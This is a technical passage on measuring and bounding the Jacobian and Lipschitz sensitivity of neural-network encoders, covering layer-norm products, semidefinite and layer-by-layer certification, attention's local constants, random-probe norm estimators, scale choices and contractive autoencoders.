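**Products of layer norms.** By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network is the product of its layers' Jacobians, and the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. If the activation's slope never exceeds 1, as with ReLU, multiplying the spectral norms of all the weight matrices gives a global bound. For other components, Zhang and colleagues list a factor of at most 1 for max pooling and 1 + ‖W₁‖₂‖W₂‖₂ for a residual block, which adds its input to the output of two weight layers.

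The calculation is fast, but it treats every layer as if it stretched the same direction most. Suppose a ReLU network has two layers whose weight matrices are diagonal, with entries (10, 0.1) in the first and (0.1, 10) in the second. Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100. The true constant is 1, because each layer shrinks tenfold the direction that the other stretches tenfold. In a deep network, such overestimates multiply from layer to layer.

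**Semidefinite programming.** A unit whose activation has slopes between α and β turns a change Δv in its pre-activation into a change Δh that satisfies

(Δh − αΔv)(Δh − βΔv) ≤ 0

LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) scales each of these inequalities by a non-negative multiplier, adds them up, and searches for the multipliers that prove the smallest L. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Because the matrix contains the weights of all layers, the method can account for one layer undoing what another did. In the two-layer example, it finds the exact constant, 1, if each unit has its own multiplier. If all units in a layer share one multiplier, the problem is easier to solve, but the bound is about 50.

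LipSDP's running time rises quickly with depth. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on networks with 60 units per layer, the version with one weight per unit took 4 seconds for 5 layers and 417 seconds for 25. LipSDP also bounds the global Lipschitz constant, so its bound is no tighter near an input where the encoder is flat.

**Exact methods for small ReLU networks.** For a ReLU network, one can check every linear region that overlaps Z and keep the largest norm. If n units may be on or off, they have up to 2ⁿ combinations, but bounds on the pre-activations can often show that many units stay on or stay off throughout Z. In the two-unit example above, moving within a ball of radius 0.1 changes the second pre-activation by at most 0.1, so that unit stays on and only two combinations remain. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) expressed the search as a mixed-integer program, with integer variables that record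 whether each unit is on or off. Their method measures distance by the sum of the absolute differences or by the largest one, rather than by Euclidean length. Other researchers split Z into parts and discard any part whose upper bound on the norm is below a norm already found elsewhere.

### The layer-by-layer method

ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Xu and Sivaranjani's method, makes semidefinite programming local and replaces the one large program with a series of small ones. For a ball of radius δ around a chosen input, it repeats the following steps at each hidden layer:

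1. Bound how fast each unit's pre-activation can change per unit of distance in the input. In the first layer this is the length of the unit's weight row.
2. Multiply the bound by δ. The pre-activation stays within this distance of its value at the centre.
3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation over that range.
4. Use these slopes to choose the weights on the layer's inequalities, and pass a matrix that summarises all layers so far to the next one.

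The single-feature sigmoid encoder above shows why the third step matters. Within radius 0.05 of x = 0, the pre-activation lies between −30 and −10, where the sigmoid's slope is at most 0.000045, so the bound is 0.009. Within radius 0.2, the pre-activation lies between −60 and 20, which includes the sigmoid's steepest point, so the bound is 50. Both values are exact for this encoder. If no unit of a ReLU network can switch inside the ball, every layer is linear there and the method can merge them into a single matrix.

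The method has three variants. Acc chooses a separate weight for each unit, Fast uses one weight per layer, and CF uses a formula that needs no optimisation. Xu and Sivaranjani tested them on a random network with 5 inputs, 30 layers of 128 units, and leaky ReLU activations, which have a slope of 0.01 instead of 0 for negative values. The product of its layer norms is 3.07 × 10¹⁰, and the spectral norm of its Jacobian at the centre of the ball is 0.0015.

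| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| 1/5 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 6.6 × 10⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 6.8 × 10⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁶ |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 | 2.7 × 10⁶ |
| 1/625 | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 1.3 × 10⁶ |
| 1/3125 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 6.0 × 10⁵ |

At the smallest radius, Acc and Fast agree with the spectral norm at the centre, which is a lower bound on the true constant, so they can hardly be tightened. At larger radii, the true constant could lie anywhere between 0.0015 and the certified value. The drop from 85,000 to 0.009 in the Acc column may mean that the network is steep somewhere between these two radii, or only that the method loses precision once many units can switch. Acc gives a slightly higher value at radius 1/625 than at 1/125, although the true constant cannot rise as the ball shrinks.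 The lower value, from 1/125, holds for every smaller ball, so it can be used at 1/625 too.

The run times of all three variants grow roughly in proportion to depth. For a network with 60 layers of 100 units, Acc took 18 minutes on a laptop, Fast took under 5 minutes and CF took 2 seconds. LipSDP took 16 minutes with the network split into blocks of 10 layers and three processes running in parallel. The gain from local information depends heavily on the network and the ball. On a ball of radius 1, Acc's bound for the 60-layer network was 6496, slightly worse than LipSDP's global bound of 5743. For a 40-layer network of the same width, Acc's bound was 0.00005 and LipSDP's was 443.

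Random networks with 5 inputs are also very different from a trained image encoder. Xu and Sivaranjani's most realistic test used images of handwritten digits and networks with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 128 units. For the network with ordinary training, Fast gave a bound of 78.7 at radius 1/2, the same for every image to three digits. The slope ranges at that radius had probably widened so far that the bound was effectively global. At radius 1/256, the bound was between about 15 and 21 for most images. The method can also bound a chosen block of consecutive layers, which is useful for an encoder inside a larger network. However, Xu and Sivaranjani have tested it only on plain feedforward networks and leave convolutional and residual networks to future work.

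### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers need separate treatment because of dot-product self-attention. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and represents each token i by a vector x_i. Self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors after a linear transformation. The weights for token i are the softmax of the scores x_iᵀAx_j over all j, where A is a learned matrix. The inputs therefore determine both the weights and the values being averaged.

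Two tokens with one component each are enough to show the consequence. Let A and the linear transformation both be 1. The new value of the first token is the average of x₁ and x₂, with weights given by the softmax of x₁² and x₁x₂. At x₁ = 0 both scores are zero and both weights are ½. Differentiating with respect to x₁ at that point gives

½ + x₂²/4

This is 25.5 for x₂ = 10 and 2500.5 for x₂ = 100. Raising x₁ by a small amount δ raises the second score by x₂δ, which shifts a share x₂δ/4 of the weight to the second token. That token is x₂ away from the first, so this shift moves the average by x₂²δ/4, and no single Lipschitz constant holds for all values of x₂. In general, the Jacobian contains the attention-weighted covariance matrix of the tokens, whose entries grow with the square of the tokens' size.

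Zhang and colleagues give a bound for transformers that is a product of only the norms of weight matrices. This bound cannot hold for dot-product attention on arbitrary inputs, which weakens the ranking of architectures they derive from it.

Attention has a local Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that for sequences of n tokens this constant is at most √n times a fixed factor, and that it does grow at this rate for reasonable sequence lengths. For very long sequences, the paper gives a different bound that does not depend on n. Most transformers keep the tokens bounded by rescaling each one with layer normalisation before the attention block.

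Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a bound that also takes the attention weights into account. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the tokens, V the linear transformation and P the matrix of attention weights, with rows P_i. Then

σ₁ ≤ ‖V‖₂ (‖P‖₂ + 2‖X‖₂² ‖A‖₂ max_i ‖M(P_i)‖₂)

where M(P_i) = diag(P_i) − P_iP_iᵀ (with P_i written as a column) is the Jacobian of the softmax. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in a row, they show that the norm of M is at most

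p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂)

This never exceeds ½. It is close to zero when nearly all the attention goes to one token, and also when the attention is spread evenly over many tokens.

In the two-token example with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, the bound is about 101, while the true spectral norm of the whole block is 25.5. Moving x₁ to 1 hardly changes the size of the tokens, but almost all the attention then goes to the second token. The bound falls to 1.46 and the true norm to 1.41. A bound that used only the sizes of the tokens and the weights would barely change.

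Yudin and colleagues tested their estimate of the softmax term on ViT-L, a large vision transformer, using 1000 ImageNet photographs. Their estimate exceeded the true norm by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the best earlier formula. These figures apply only to the norm of M. Their bound for the whole block can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, which is faster than √n, although they report that it is tighter in practice on the vision models they tried.

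The inequality also applies to one input at a time. The inputs (0, 10) and (1, 10) are 1 apart, so the local constant is at least 25.5 on any ball around (1, 10) with a radius above 1, even though the bound at the centre is 1.46. To certify the ball, you need the largest value of the inequality's right-hand side anywhere inside it.

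## Estimating the norm and comparing encoders

Certifying a local Lipschitz constant can take minutes even for a small network. Computing the squared Frobenius norm at one input takes much less computation, and a single extra pass through the network gives a rough estimate. Deciding whether two values are comparable is harder, because a change of units alone can multiply the norm by thousands.

### Exact computation

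Deep-learning libraries compute derivatives by automatic differentiation, which has two modes. Reverse mode takes a vector u with one component per feature and returns the vector–Jacobian product uᵀJ in a backward pass. Forward mode takes a vector v of the same size as the input and returns the Jacobian–vector product Jv in a forward pass. Neither mode needs to build J.

If u is 1 for one feature and 0 for the others, uᵀJ is that feature's gradient, which is one row of J. An exact calculation therefore takes p backward passes, one per feature, or d forward-mode passes, one per column. For an encoder with 768 features and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, this is 768 backward passes or 150,528 forward-mode passes per image. Storing the Jacobian's roughly 116 million entries as 32-bit numbers would take 462 megabytes, but you can discard each row after adding its squared length to the total.

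A single backward pass can compute the chosen feature's gradient for every image in a batch if you differentiate the sum of that feature over the batch. This works because each image's features normally depend on that image alone. Batch normalisation in training mode breaks this condition by rescaling each image's activations with statistics of the whole batch, so the network needs to be in evaluation mode.

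### Two random-probe estimators

Random vectors, or probes, make it possible to estimate the norm in far fewer passes. In input space, the algorithm is:

1. Draw a vector v of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Compute Jv with one forward-mode pass.
3. Record ‖Jv‖².
4. Repeat n times and average.

In output space, it is:

1. Draw p independent Gaussian numbers and divide the vector by its length, which gives a random unit vector u.
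2. Compute the single number u·f(x), treating u as a constant.
3. Differentiate it with respect to x in one backward pass, which gives uᵀJ.
4. Record p‖uᵀJ‖².
5. Repeat n times and average.

Both estimates are unbiased: on average they equal the squared norm. For the Gaussian vector v, this is the earlier noise formula with σ = 1. Here it is exact, because the pass multiplies v by J instead of feeding a noisy image to the encoder. For the unit vector, flipping the sign of one component gives an equally likely vector, so the product of two different components averages to zero. The squares of the p components add up to 1 and by symmetry have the same average, 1/p. Hence E[uuᵀ] = I/p, and

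p · E‖uᵀJ‖² = p · tr(Jᵀ E[uuᵀ] J) = ‖J‖_F²

*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) analyses the output-space version, which Varga and colleagues had already used. The paper's equation 8 leaves out the factor p (C in the paper's notation, for the number of classes), although its Algorithm 1 includes it. In training, this omission only rescales the penalty's weight. But using equation 8 to measure a 768-feature encoder would give a value 768 times too small.

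Varga and colleagues prove more generally that any probe u with E[uuᵀ] = I gives an unbiased estimate. The toy encoder shows how much the choice of probe matters. Its Jacobian at (1, 1) has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), so the squared norm is 50. A single output-space probe gives the following:

| Probe | Possible estimates | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian vector | 0 upwards | 64 |
| Random unit vector, result times p | 10 to 90 | 28 |
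| One random feature, result times p | 18 or 82 | 32 |
| Random signs (each component 1 or −1) | 26 or 74 | 24 |

The order of the last three depends on the Jacobian. If only one of 768 features responds to the input, picking a random feature gives zero 767 times out of 768.

The probe also has to be random, because a fixed probe gives the same result every time. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, set every component of u to 1, which gives the sum of the rows of J in one pass, and use this sum to describe the linear region around an input. For the toy encoder the sum is (7, 5), and its squared length is 74 however many times the calculation is repeated.

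### The error of one probe

To find the variance of a Gaussian probe, write v in terms of the singular directions of J. Its components zᵢ along them are again independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, so

‖Jv‖² = Σ σᵢ² zᵢ²

Each zᵢ² has variance 2, and the variance of the estimate is therefore 2Σσᵢ⁴. A Gaussian probe in output space has the same variance.

The two encoders in the earlier example both have squared norm 100. For the encoder with a single singular value of 10, a single-probe estimate has a standard deviation of √20,000 ≈ 141, a relative error of about 141%. For the encoder with a hundred singular values of 1, the standard deviation is √200 ≈ 14, a relative error of about 14%.

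For a random unit vector, Hoffman and colleagues derive the variance

(2p Σσᵢ⁴ − 2‖J‖_F⁴) / (p + 2)

If the two encoders have 100 features each, the relative error is 139% for the first and zero for the second. The second encoder has JJᵀ = I, so every unit vector gives the same estimate.

The relative variance of a Gaussian probe is at most 2 divided by the stable rank. With n probes, the relative error is therefore at most

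√(2 / (n × stable rank))

Reducing the error to 5% takes 32 probes when the stable rank is 25 and 800 when it is 1. In the second case, the exact calculation takes less compute because it needs only 768 backward passes.

An average over many images needs fewer probes per image, because the errors at different images are independent. Let B be the variance of the squared norm between images and W the variance that one probe adds. With N images and n probes on each, the variance of the average is (B + W/n)/N. For a fixed total of K = Nn probes, this equals (nB + W)/K, which is smallest when n = 1, so it is usually better to use one probe on each of many images than many probes on each of a few.

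### Finding the leading singular values

When one probe has a large relative error, a few directions dominate the norm, and it is then cheap to find them and measure them separately. To estimate the k largest singular values:

1. Draw k Gaussian vectors v and compute Jv for each.
2. Find k perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q_k that span the results.
3. Compute each qᵢᵀJ with a backward pass, and stack them into a k-by-d matrix B.
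4. Take the singular values of B.

These estimates never exceed the corresponding singular values of J. If J has only one nonzero singular value, k = 1 gives it exactly, because Jv points in the only direction the features can move. In that case, two passes give a more accurate estimate than 800 random probes.

In other cases the method can still carry part of the load. With q₁, …, q_k as the columns of a matrix Q,

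‖J‖_F² = ‖B‖_F² + ‖J − QB‖_F²

The first term is known exactly, so only the second needs random probes. Each probe is a Gaussian vector u, minus its components along the vectors qᵢ, and is used in a backward pass to estimate the second term.

Estimates of the singular values can be much too low if the singular values decrease slowly. Another round, starting from the rows of B instead of random vectors, improves the estimates. For the toy encoder with k = 1 and the starting vector (1, 0), the estimate of σ₁ is 6.40 after one round and 6.704 after two, while the true value is 6.708.

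An estimate of σ₁ also gives the stable rank. Walker and colleagues average the stable rank over a data set and call it the effective rank.

### What it costs in practice

Training with the norm as a penalty takes more computation than measuring it, because training also requires differentiating the estimate with respect to the weights. Hoffman and colleagues found that, with one probe per image, training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. It took about twice as long for ResNet-18, a residual network, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

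On the digits, they also compared one probe, three probes and the exact calculation, and found almost no difference in test accuracy or the final norm. They used batches of 100 images. If the norms in a batch are similar, the batch average has a relative error of at most about 14%, even when the stable rank is 1.

Both networks had ten outputs, but the compute needed for a probe barely depends on the number of outputs. Probes would have helped Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. They wanted to penalise the norm at the layer just before the classifier head, which has 1024 features in their VGG-13 network. They found that its gradient took too much compute, so they penalised the norm at the class scores instead, and they had enough compute for only one training run per setting.

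### Sampling images, features and entries

Munn and colleagues also tested three simpler ways to estimate geometric complexity, the average of the squared norm over a data set. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, they used fewer images, a random selection of features, or a random selection of the Jacobian's entries. All three methods gave estimates close to the full value across 20 repetitions.

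Sampling 64 of 768 features and multiplying the result by 12 cuts the number of backward passes from 768 to 64. Sampling scattered entries saves much less, because a backward pass computes a whole row even if you need only one entry. The tests covered only one network, and feature sampling would be far less accurate for an encoder in which a few features account for most of the norm.

For the number of images, they state a guarantee. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, then with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the true average exceeds the average over m random images by at most

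L √(log(2/δ) / (2m))

This constant cannot be right, because doubling all the features multiplies both averages by 4 but the margin by only 2. Repeated doubling would make the margin negligible compared with the averages, so a handful of images would be enough for any encoder.

The correct margin follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error in an average of independent numbers. In place of L, it has the range of the numbers being averaged, which here are values of ‖J‖_F². L limits only the spectral norm. With r as the smaller of p and d, the squared Frobenius norm can lie anywhere between 0 and rL², so the margin is

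rL² √(log(2/δ) / (2m))

The published proof assumes that ‖J‖_F² is at most L², which omits the factor r. It then uses L² in an exponent where it should use L⁴. For 768 features, L = 10, 10,000 images and δ = 0.1, correcting both errors raises the margin from 0.12 to 940.

The corrected margin is usually too large to be useful, because it allows for rare images with enormous norms. The standard error of the sampled values is a better guide, as long as you also check whether a few images account for most of the total.

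### Finite differences

Some encoders are available only through an interface that returns features and no gradients. You can then replace Jv with

(f(x + hv) − f(x)) / h

for a small step h. For the toy encoder, the expected squared length of this vector is 50 + 1989h² plus smaller terms, by the same calculation as for noisy inputs. Using (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / (2h) instead reduces the coefficient from 1989 to 1034, because the second derivatives cancel.

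The step can also be too small. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so with h = 10⁻⁷ the toy features change by only a few rounding steps. In the common 16-bit format, the spacing near 1 is about 0.001, so even h = 0.001 is too small. One can check the step size by trying several values of h and looking for a range in which the estimate stays constant.

Finite differences also work when part of the calculation is a physical system. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to predict how a robot's control input will change the encoding of its camera image. They measure a model's sensitivity by the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian with respect to the control input. To find the true response, they change the control slightly, encode the image that actually results, and measure how far the encoding has moved. In a simulated steering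 task, the model's response near an obstacle was smaller than the true one. The two responses can be compared because both are distances in the same feature space, but two separately trained encoders have no such common scale.

### Changes of scale

Suppose a classifier head on top of the toy encoder computes the score

h₁ + h₂ − 1.5

and chooses class A if the score is positive. At (1, 1) both features are 1 and the score is 0.5. Now double both features and halve their weights in the head. The score is ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 − 1.5, which is again 0.5, and the two versions agree at every other input too. No decision changes, but every entry of J has doubled, so the squared norm has risen from 50 to 200.

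A classifier that picks the nearest stored example needs no adjustment, because doubling the features doubles every distance and keeps their order the same. The scale can matter if someone trains a new head with weight decay, because larger features need smaller weights, which are penalized less. An autoencoder with tied weights, whose decoder reuses the encoder's weight matrix, also restricts this kind of rescaling.

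**Pixel units.** Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 makes the derivative with respect to each pixel 255 times as large, so the squared norm grows by a factor of 65,025. Subtracting a mean has no effect, but dividing by a standard deviation s multiplies the squared norm by s².

Hoffman and colleagues report average norms (not squared) of 32.9 for a network trained on digits and 115.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, both without regularisation. They divided the digits' pixel values by 0.3081 and rescaled the CIFAR-10 values to run from −1 to 1. If they took the derivatives with respect to these rescaled pixels, the norms for pixels between 0 and 1 are about 107 and 230, and the ratio between the two networks falls from 3.5 to 2.2.

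Normalising each input component separately can reverse the ranking of two encoders. For example, two encoders with one feature each and gradients (2, 0) and (0, 3) have squared norms of 4 and 9. If the input components have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, dividing each component by its standard deviation changes the squared norms to 4 and 2.25. Equal noise on the normalised components corresponds to less noise on the second original component than on the first, so choosing a normalisation also means choosing how much noise to assume on each component.

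**Resolution.** Suppose a second encoder takes images with twice as many pixels along each side, averages each 2 × 2 block, and passes the result to the first encoder. Each small pixel then has a quarter of the effect of the large pixel it belongs to, so the four pixels in a block contribute 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 as much to the squared norm as the large pixel did. The features are the same, but the squared norm is a quarter as large because averaging partly cancels independent noise in neighbouring pixels.

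We can correct for differences in pixel units and resolution by treating normalisation and resizing as the first layers of each encoder and differentiating both encoders with respect to the same original image.

**Number of features.** Including every feature twice doubles the squared norm without adding any information. Dividing the squared norm by the number of features, p, corrects for this, but adding p constant features to the encoder then halves the result.

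**Unit length.** Many applications compare images by the angle between their feature vectors, so they divide each vector by its length. With e = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, the squared norm of the new Jacobian is

(‖J‖_F² − ‖eᵀJ‖²) / ‖f(x)‖²

The subtraction removes the effect of changes in the feature vector's length. For the toy encoder at (1, 1), the squared length of f(x) is 2 and ‖eᵀJ‖² is 74/2 = 37, so the value is (50 − 37)/2 = 6.5. Doubling the features leaves it at 6.5. But when the original feature vector is very short, a small change to it can greatly change its direction, and the normalised norm becomes very large.

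### Normalised versions

For encoders that don't normalise their features, one option is to divide the average squared norm by the total variance of the features over the data. Doubling all the features multiplies both quantities by 4, so the ratio doesn't change. Multiplying the ratio by the variance of the input noise gives the squared displacement that the noise causes in the features, relative to their total variance.

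The ratio often cannot fall below a certain value. Munn and colleagues assume that the data satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which means that

total variance of the features ≤ c × average squared norm

for a constant c that depends on the distribution of the inputs but not on the encoder. The ratio is then at least 1/c. In other words, an encoder cannot keep the images apart and also be flat at nearly all of them. If the data fall into well-separated clusters, c can be very large, and the encoder can change mainly in the gaps.

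Dividing by the total variance does not correct for features on different scales. If one feature has a much larger variance than the others, it dominates both the numerator and the denominator. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation beforehand solves this, but it also magnifies features that hardly vary and may contain little except noise.

Munn and colleagues divide by distances between classes instead. Let k be the number of classes and d_ij the distance between the average feature vectors of classes i and j. Their measure, geometric collapse, is

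average squared norm / (k − 1) × Σ 1/d_ij²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different classes. It needs labels, and its value depends on which classes you choose.

The two remedies can give different results. Suppose two encoders both have an average squared norm of 4 and a total feature variance of 100, so the ratio is 0.04 for each. Suppose also that there are two equally common classes, whose averages are 15 apart in the first encoder and 3 apart in the second. The geometric collapse is then 8/225 ≈ 0.036 for the first and 8/9 ≈ 0.89 for the second. Most of the variance in the second encoder is within the classes, so the same noise is much more likely to obscure the difference between them.

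Geometric collapse also grows with the number of classes. The sum has k(k − 1) terms, so for a given average of 1/d_ij² the measure is proportional to k. Dividing it by k makes values easier to compare across data sets with different numbers of classes, although a single pair of very close classes can still dominate the sum.

A third approach is to compare only checkpoints, or saved models, of the same architecture on the same images. Pixel units, resolution and the number of features then cancel in the ratio of their norms, but the scale of the features may not, because training can shrink all of them. For their world models, An and colleagues correct for this by dividing each displacement by the typical distance the encoding moves between successive clean frames. They then divide the result by that of a reference checkpoint from the same task, training run and model family. They warn against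 using the ratio to compare families. A model that gives nearly the same encoding for every image can also score well, so they check separately that different states remain distinguishable.

| Measure | Doubling all features | Changing pixel units | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | × 4 | changes | depends on every choice of scale |
| Squared norm after scaling to unit length | no change | changes | unstable where features are close to zero |
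| Divided by feature variance | no change | changes | variance may be irrelevant to the task |
| Geometric collapse | no change | changes | needs labels, grows with number of classes |
| Ratio of squared norms to a reference checkpoint | × 4 if only one is doubled | no change | valid only within one model family |
| Stable rank | no change | no change | contains no information about size |

(The third column assumes that all pixels change by the same factor, and that both checkpoints in a ratio use the same units.)

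### Features, class scores or probabilities

In a classifier, you can measure sensitivity at the features, the class scores (logits), or the softmax probabilities. Novak and colleagues used the probabilities and report, without giving figures, that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well. Varga and colleagues, however, concluded that the Jacobian of the logits is the better one to penalise in training.

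Varga and colleagues trained networks on 2000 handwritten digits, with ten runs per method. Mean test accuracy was 97.63% when they penalised the Jacobian of the probabilities, 97.76% when they penalised the Jacobian of the logits, and 97.79% when they used a random probe of the logits' Jacobian. Only the last differed significantly from the first. The advantage of using the logits is therefore small, and it was measured on only one task.

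Both findings can hold, because a good measurement is not always a good training target. With q as the vector of probabilities, the two Jacobians are related by

J_prob = (diag(q) − qqᵀ) J_logit

With two classes, each probability's gradient is q(1 − q) times as long as the gradient of the logit difference, where q is now the probability of one class. Suppose the difference is 2 and its gradient has length 1. Then q is 0.881 and the probability's gradient has length 0.105. Multiplying both logits by 3 changes no decision, but it raises q to 0.998 and shortens the probability's gradient to 0.0074. The squared norm rises by a factor of 9 for the logits and falls by a factor of about 200 for the probabilities.

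A network can therefore reduce a penalty on the probabilities by becoming more confident, without responding less to its input. The factor q(1 − q) also weakens the penalty's effect on the weights once the network is confident. Varga and colleagues prefer logits because of this shrinking of gradients.

The same factor can be useful for measurement. Novak and colleagues compared thousands of networks with different widths, depths and initial weights, whose logits could have very different scales. Softmax puts their outputs on the same scale from 0 to 1. But the factor also reflects how confident the network is, which is closely related to its loss on a test image. Some of the improvement in prediction may therefore come from confidence rather than from how steeply the network responds to its input.

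Novak and colleagues derive an approximate relationship between the loss and the norm for the correct class. Their derivation omits products between the gradients of different class scores, which can be large. For two classes whose scores have opposite gradients, it gives half the true squared norm.

An encoder that others will use with a new head requires measuring the sensitivity of the features themselves, because neither of these layers is enough. The Jacobian of the logits is WJ, where W contains the old head's weights, so it omits any movement of the features that W maps to zero, and a new head may depend on that movement.

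## How training lowers an encoder's sensitivity

The contractive autoencoder of Rifai and colleagues learns under a penalty on the sensitivity of the features themselves. Its training loss is

Σ_x [ L(x, g(f(x))) + λ‖J(x)‖_F² ]

where the sum runs over the training inputs and L measures the reconstruction error. For a one-layer sigmoid encoder, computing the penalty takes about as much work as computing the reconstruction error.

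### Why the features do not become constant

If the loss contained only the penalty, the best encoder would return the same features for every input, because its Jacobian would be zero. Including the reconstruction error in the loss prevents this, since a decoder that always receives the same features always returns the same image.

The encoder and decoder can still bring the penalty as close to zero as you like, without changing the reconstruction, if the encoder shrinks all its features and the decoder enlarges them again. Rifai and colleagues prevented this with tied weights. The encoder uses the matrix W and the decoder uses its transpose Wᵀ, so shrinking one shrinks the other. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, stress that the method's success depends strongly on this constraint.

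A linear encoder, for which the penalty is just weight decay, shows how the two terms settle. Suppose that the data have mean zero and variance vᵢ along their i-th principal axis, that the reconstruction error is the squared distance, and that there are enough features to represent every axis. With tied weights, the best W lines up with the principal axes, and the loss per input splits into one part for each axis:

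vᵢ(1 − sᵢ)² + λsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the squared singular value of W along axis i. It is also the fraction of the input's component along that axis that reaches the reconstruction. Setting the derivative to zero gives

sᵢ = 1 − λ/(2vᵢ), or 0 if vᵢ is below λ/2

Without the penalty, every sᵢ would be 1. With λ = 0.2, sᵢ is 0.99 for an axis with variance 10, 0.9 for an axis with variance 1, and 0 for an axis with variance 0.05. The penalty applies equally to all directions, but shrinking a direction adds more reconstruction error when the data vary more along it, so training mainly contracts the directions with low variance.

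Weight decay and the contractive penalty differ when the encoder has sigmoid units, because saturation lowers the contractive penalty but not the sum of the squared weights. The sigmoid is flat where its output is near zero, so sparse autoencoders, which are trained to keep most features near zero, probably become somewhat contractive as a side effect.

### Classification results

Rifai and colleagues compared six ways of learning 1000 sigmoid features from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They also compared five of the six on grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs. They first trained each model without labels, then used its weights as the starting point for a classifier and trained the whole network with labels. The Jacobian norms and shares of saturated features in the table are for the encoders before the training with labels. A feature counts as saturated if its value is below 0.05 or above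 0.95.

| Model | MNIST error | Mean ‖J‖_F (10⁻⁴) | Saturated | CIFAR error | Mean ‖J‖_F (10⁻⁵) | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive autoencoder | 1.14% | 0.73 | 86% | 47.86% | 2.40 | 86% |
| Denoising, Gaussian noise | 1.18% | 0.86 | 18% | 54.81% | 4.94 | 20% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.30% | 2.50 | 79% | – | – | – |
| Denoising, binary noise | 1.57% | 7.87 | 68% | 49.03% | 4.85 | 81% |
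| Autoencoder with weight decay | 1.68% | 5.00 | 13% | 55.03% | 34.9 | 23% |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.78% | 17.5 | 50% | 55.47% | 44.9 | 23% |

(A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and learns to restore the clean one. Binary noise sets a random fraction of the pixels to zero. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a probabilistic model whose features have the same sigmoid formula.)

The published norms can be compared only with one another, and only within one data set, because they must include some scaling factor. An unsaturated sigmoid unit has a slope of at least 0.0475, and the Gaussian denoising model had about 820 such units per digit, so its norm should be at least 1.36 times the typical length of their weight rows. If 0.000086 were the unscaled norm in pixel units, those rows could have a typical length of only about 0.00006. With weights that small, the features would hardly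 differ between digits, and a decoder with the same weights could not reconstruct the digits.

On the photographs, ranking the models by norm gives the same order as ranking them by error. On the digits, the one exception is that the denoising model with binary noise has a higher norm than the model with weight decay (7.87 against 5.00) but a lower error (1.57% against 1.68%). The sizes of the differences in norm and error match less well than the rankings. On the photographs, the two denoising models have almost the same norm, but their errors differ by nearly 6 percentage points. The weight-decay model has seven times the norm of the Gaussian denoising model, and its error is only 0.2 points higher.

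The contractive and Gaussian denoising models have the lowest norms on MNIST, but for different reasons. Most of the contractive model's features are saturated, while most of the denoising model's are not, so its low norm must come from smaller weights. The two models' errors differ by four images in 10,000. On the photographs, however, the two heavily saturated models perform much better than the rest, so saturation may matter there in a way the norm does not measure.

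I don't think the table proves that lowering the norm improves classification. Rifai and colleagues chose each model's settings for the best accuracy after training with labels, so the table compares five or six tuned methods. It does not show how the error changes when only λ changes.

They also stacked two contractive layers and compared the result with three-layer networks of other kinds on seven harder tasks. The two-layer network had the lowest error on four of them, including digits on top of photographs (15.5%, against 16.3% for the best of the others). On rotated digits, three denoising layers did slightly better. The contractive network trailed by the most on digits with random noise in the background, where its error was 10.9%, against 6.7% for three stacked Boltzmann machines. The penalty need not help with such noise, because it concerns tiny changes around each training image,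 and a background full of noise is a large change.

Chen and colleagues combined the contractive and denoising autoencoders by penalising the encoder's Jacobian at corrupted inputs. A standard classifier given 50 features from the combined model reached 93.8% accuracy on 9000 test digits, compared with 93.3% for features from either autoencoder alone. They report no error bars, and their corruption was hardly noise, since it set the same ten pixels to zero in every image.

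### What noise in the input does

Bishop's argument explains how the Gaussian denoising model reached a low norm without any explicit penalty. Write r(x) = g(f(x)) for the whole reconstruction map, J_r for its Jacobian and e = r(x) − x for the error on the clean input. Add noise ε with mean zero and covariance σ²I, and expand the k-th output to second order:

r_k(x + ε) ≈ r_k(x) + (J_r ε)_k + ½ εᵀH_k ε

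where H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of r_k. Training compares the output with the clean x, so the squared error is the squared length of e plus the two noise terms. Now average over the noise. The terms linear in ε vanish, the average of ‖J_r ε‖² is σ²‖J_r‖_F², and the average of εᵀH_k ε is σ² tr H_k. To order σ² this leaves

E‖r(x + ε) − x‖² ≈ ‖e‖² + σ²‖J_r‖_F² + σ² Σ_k e_k tr H_k

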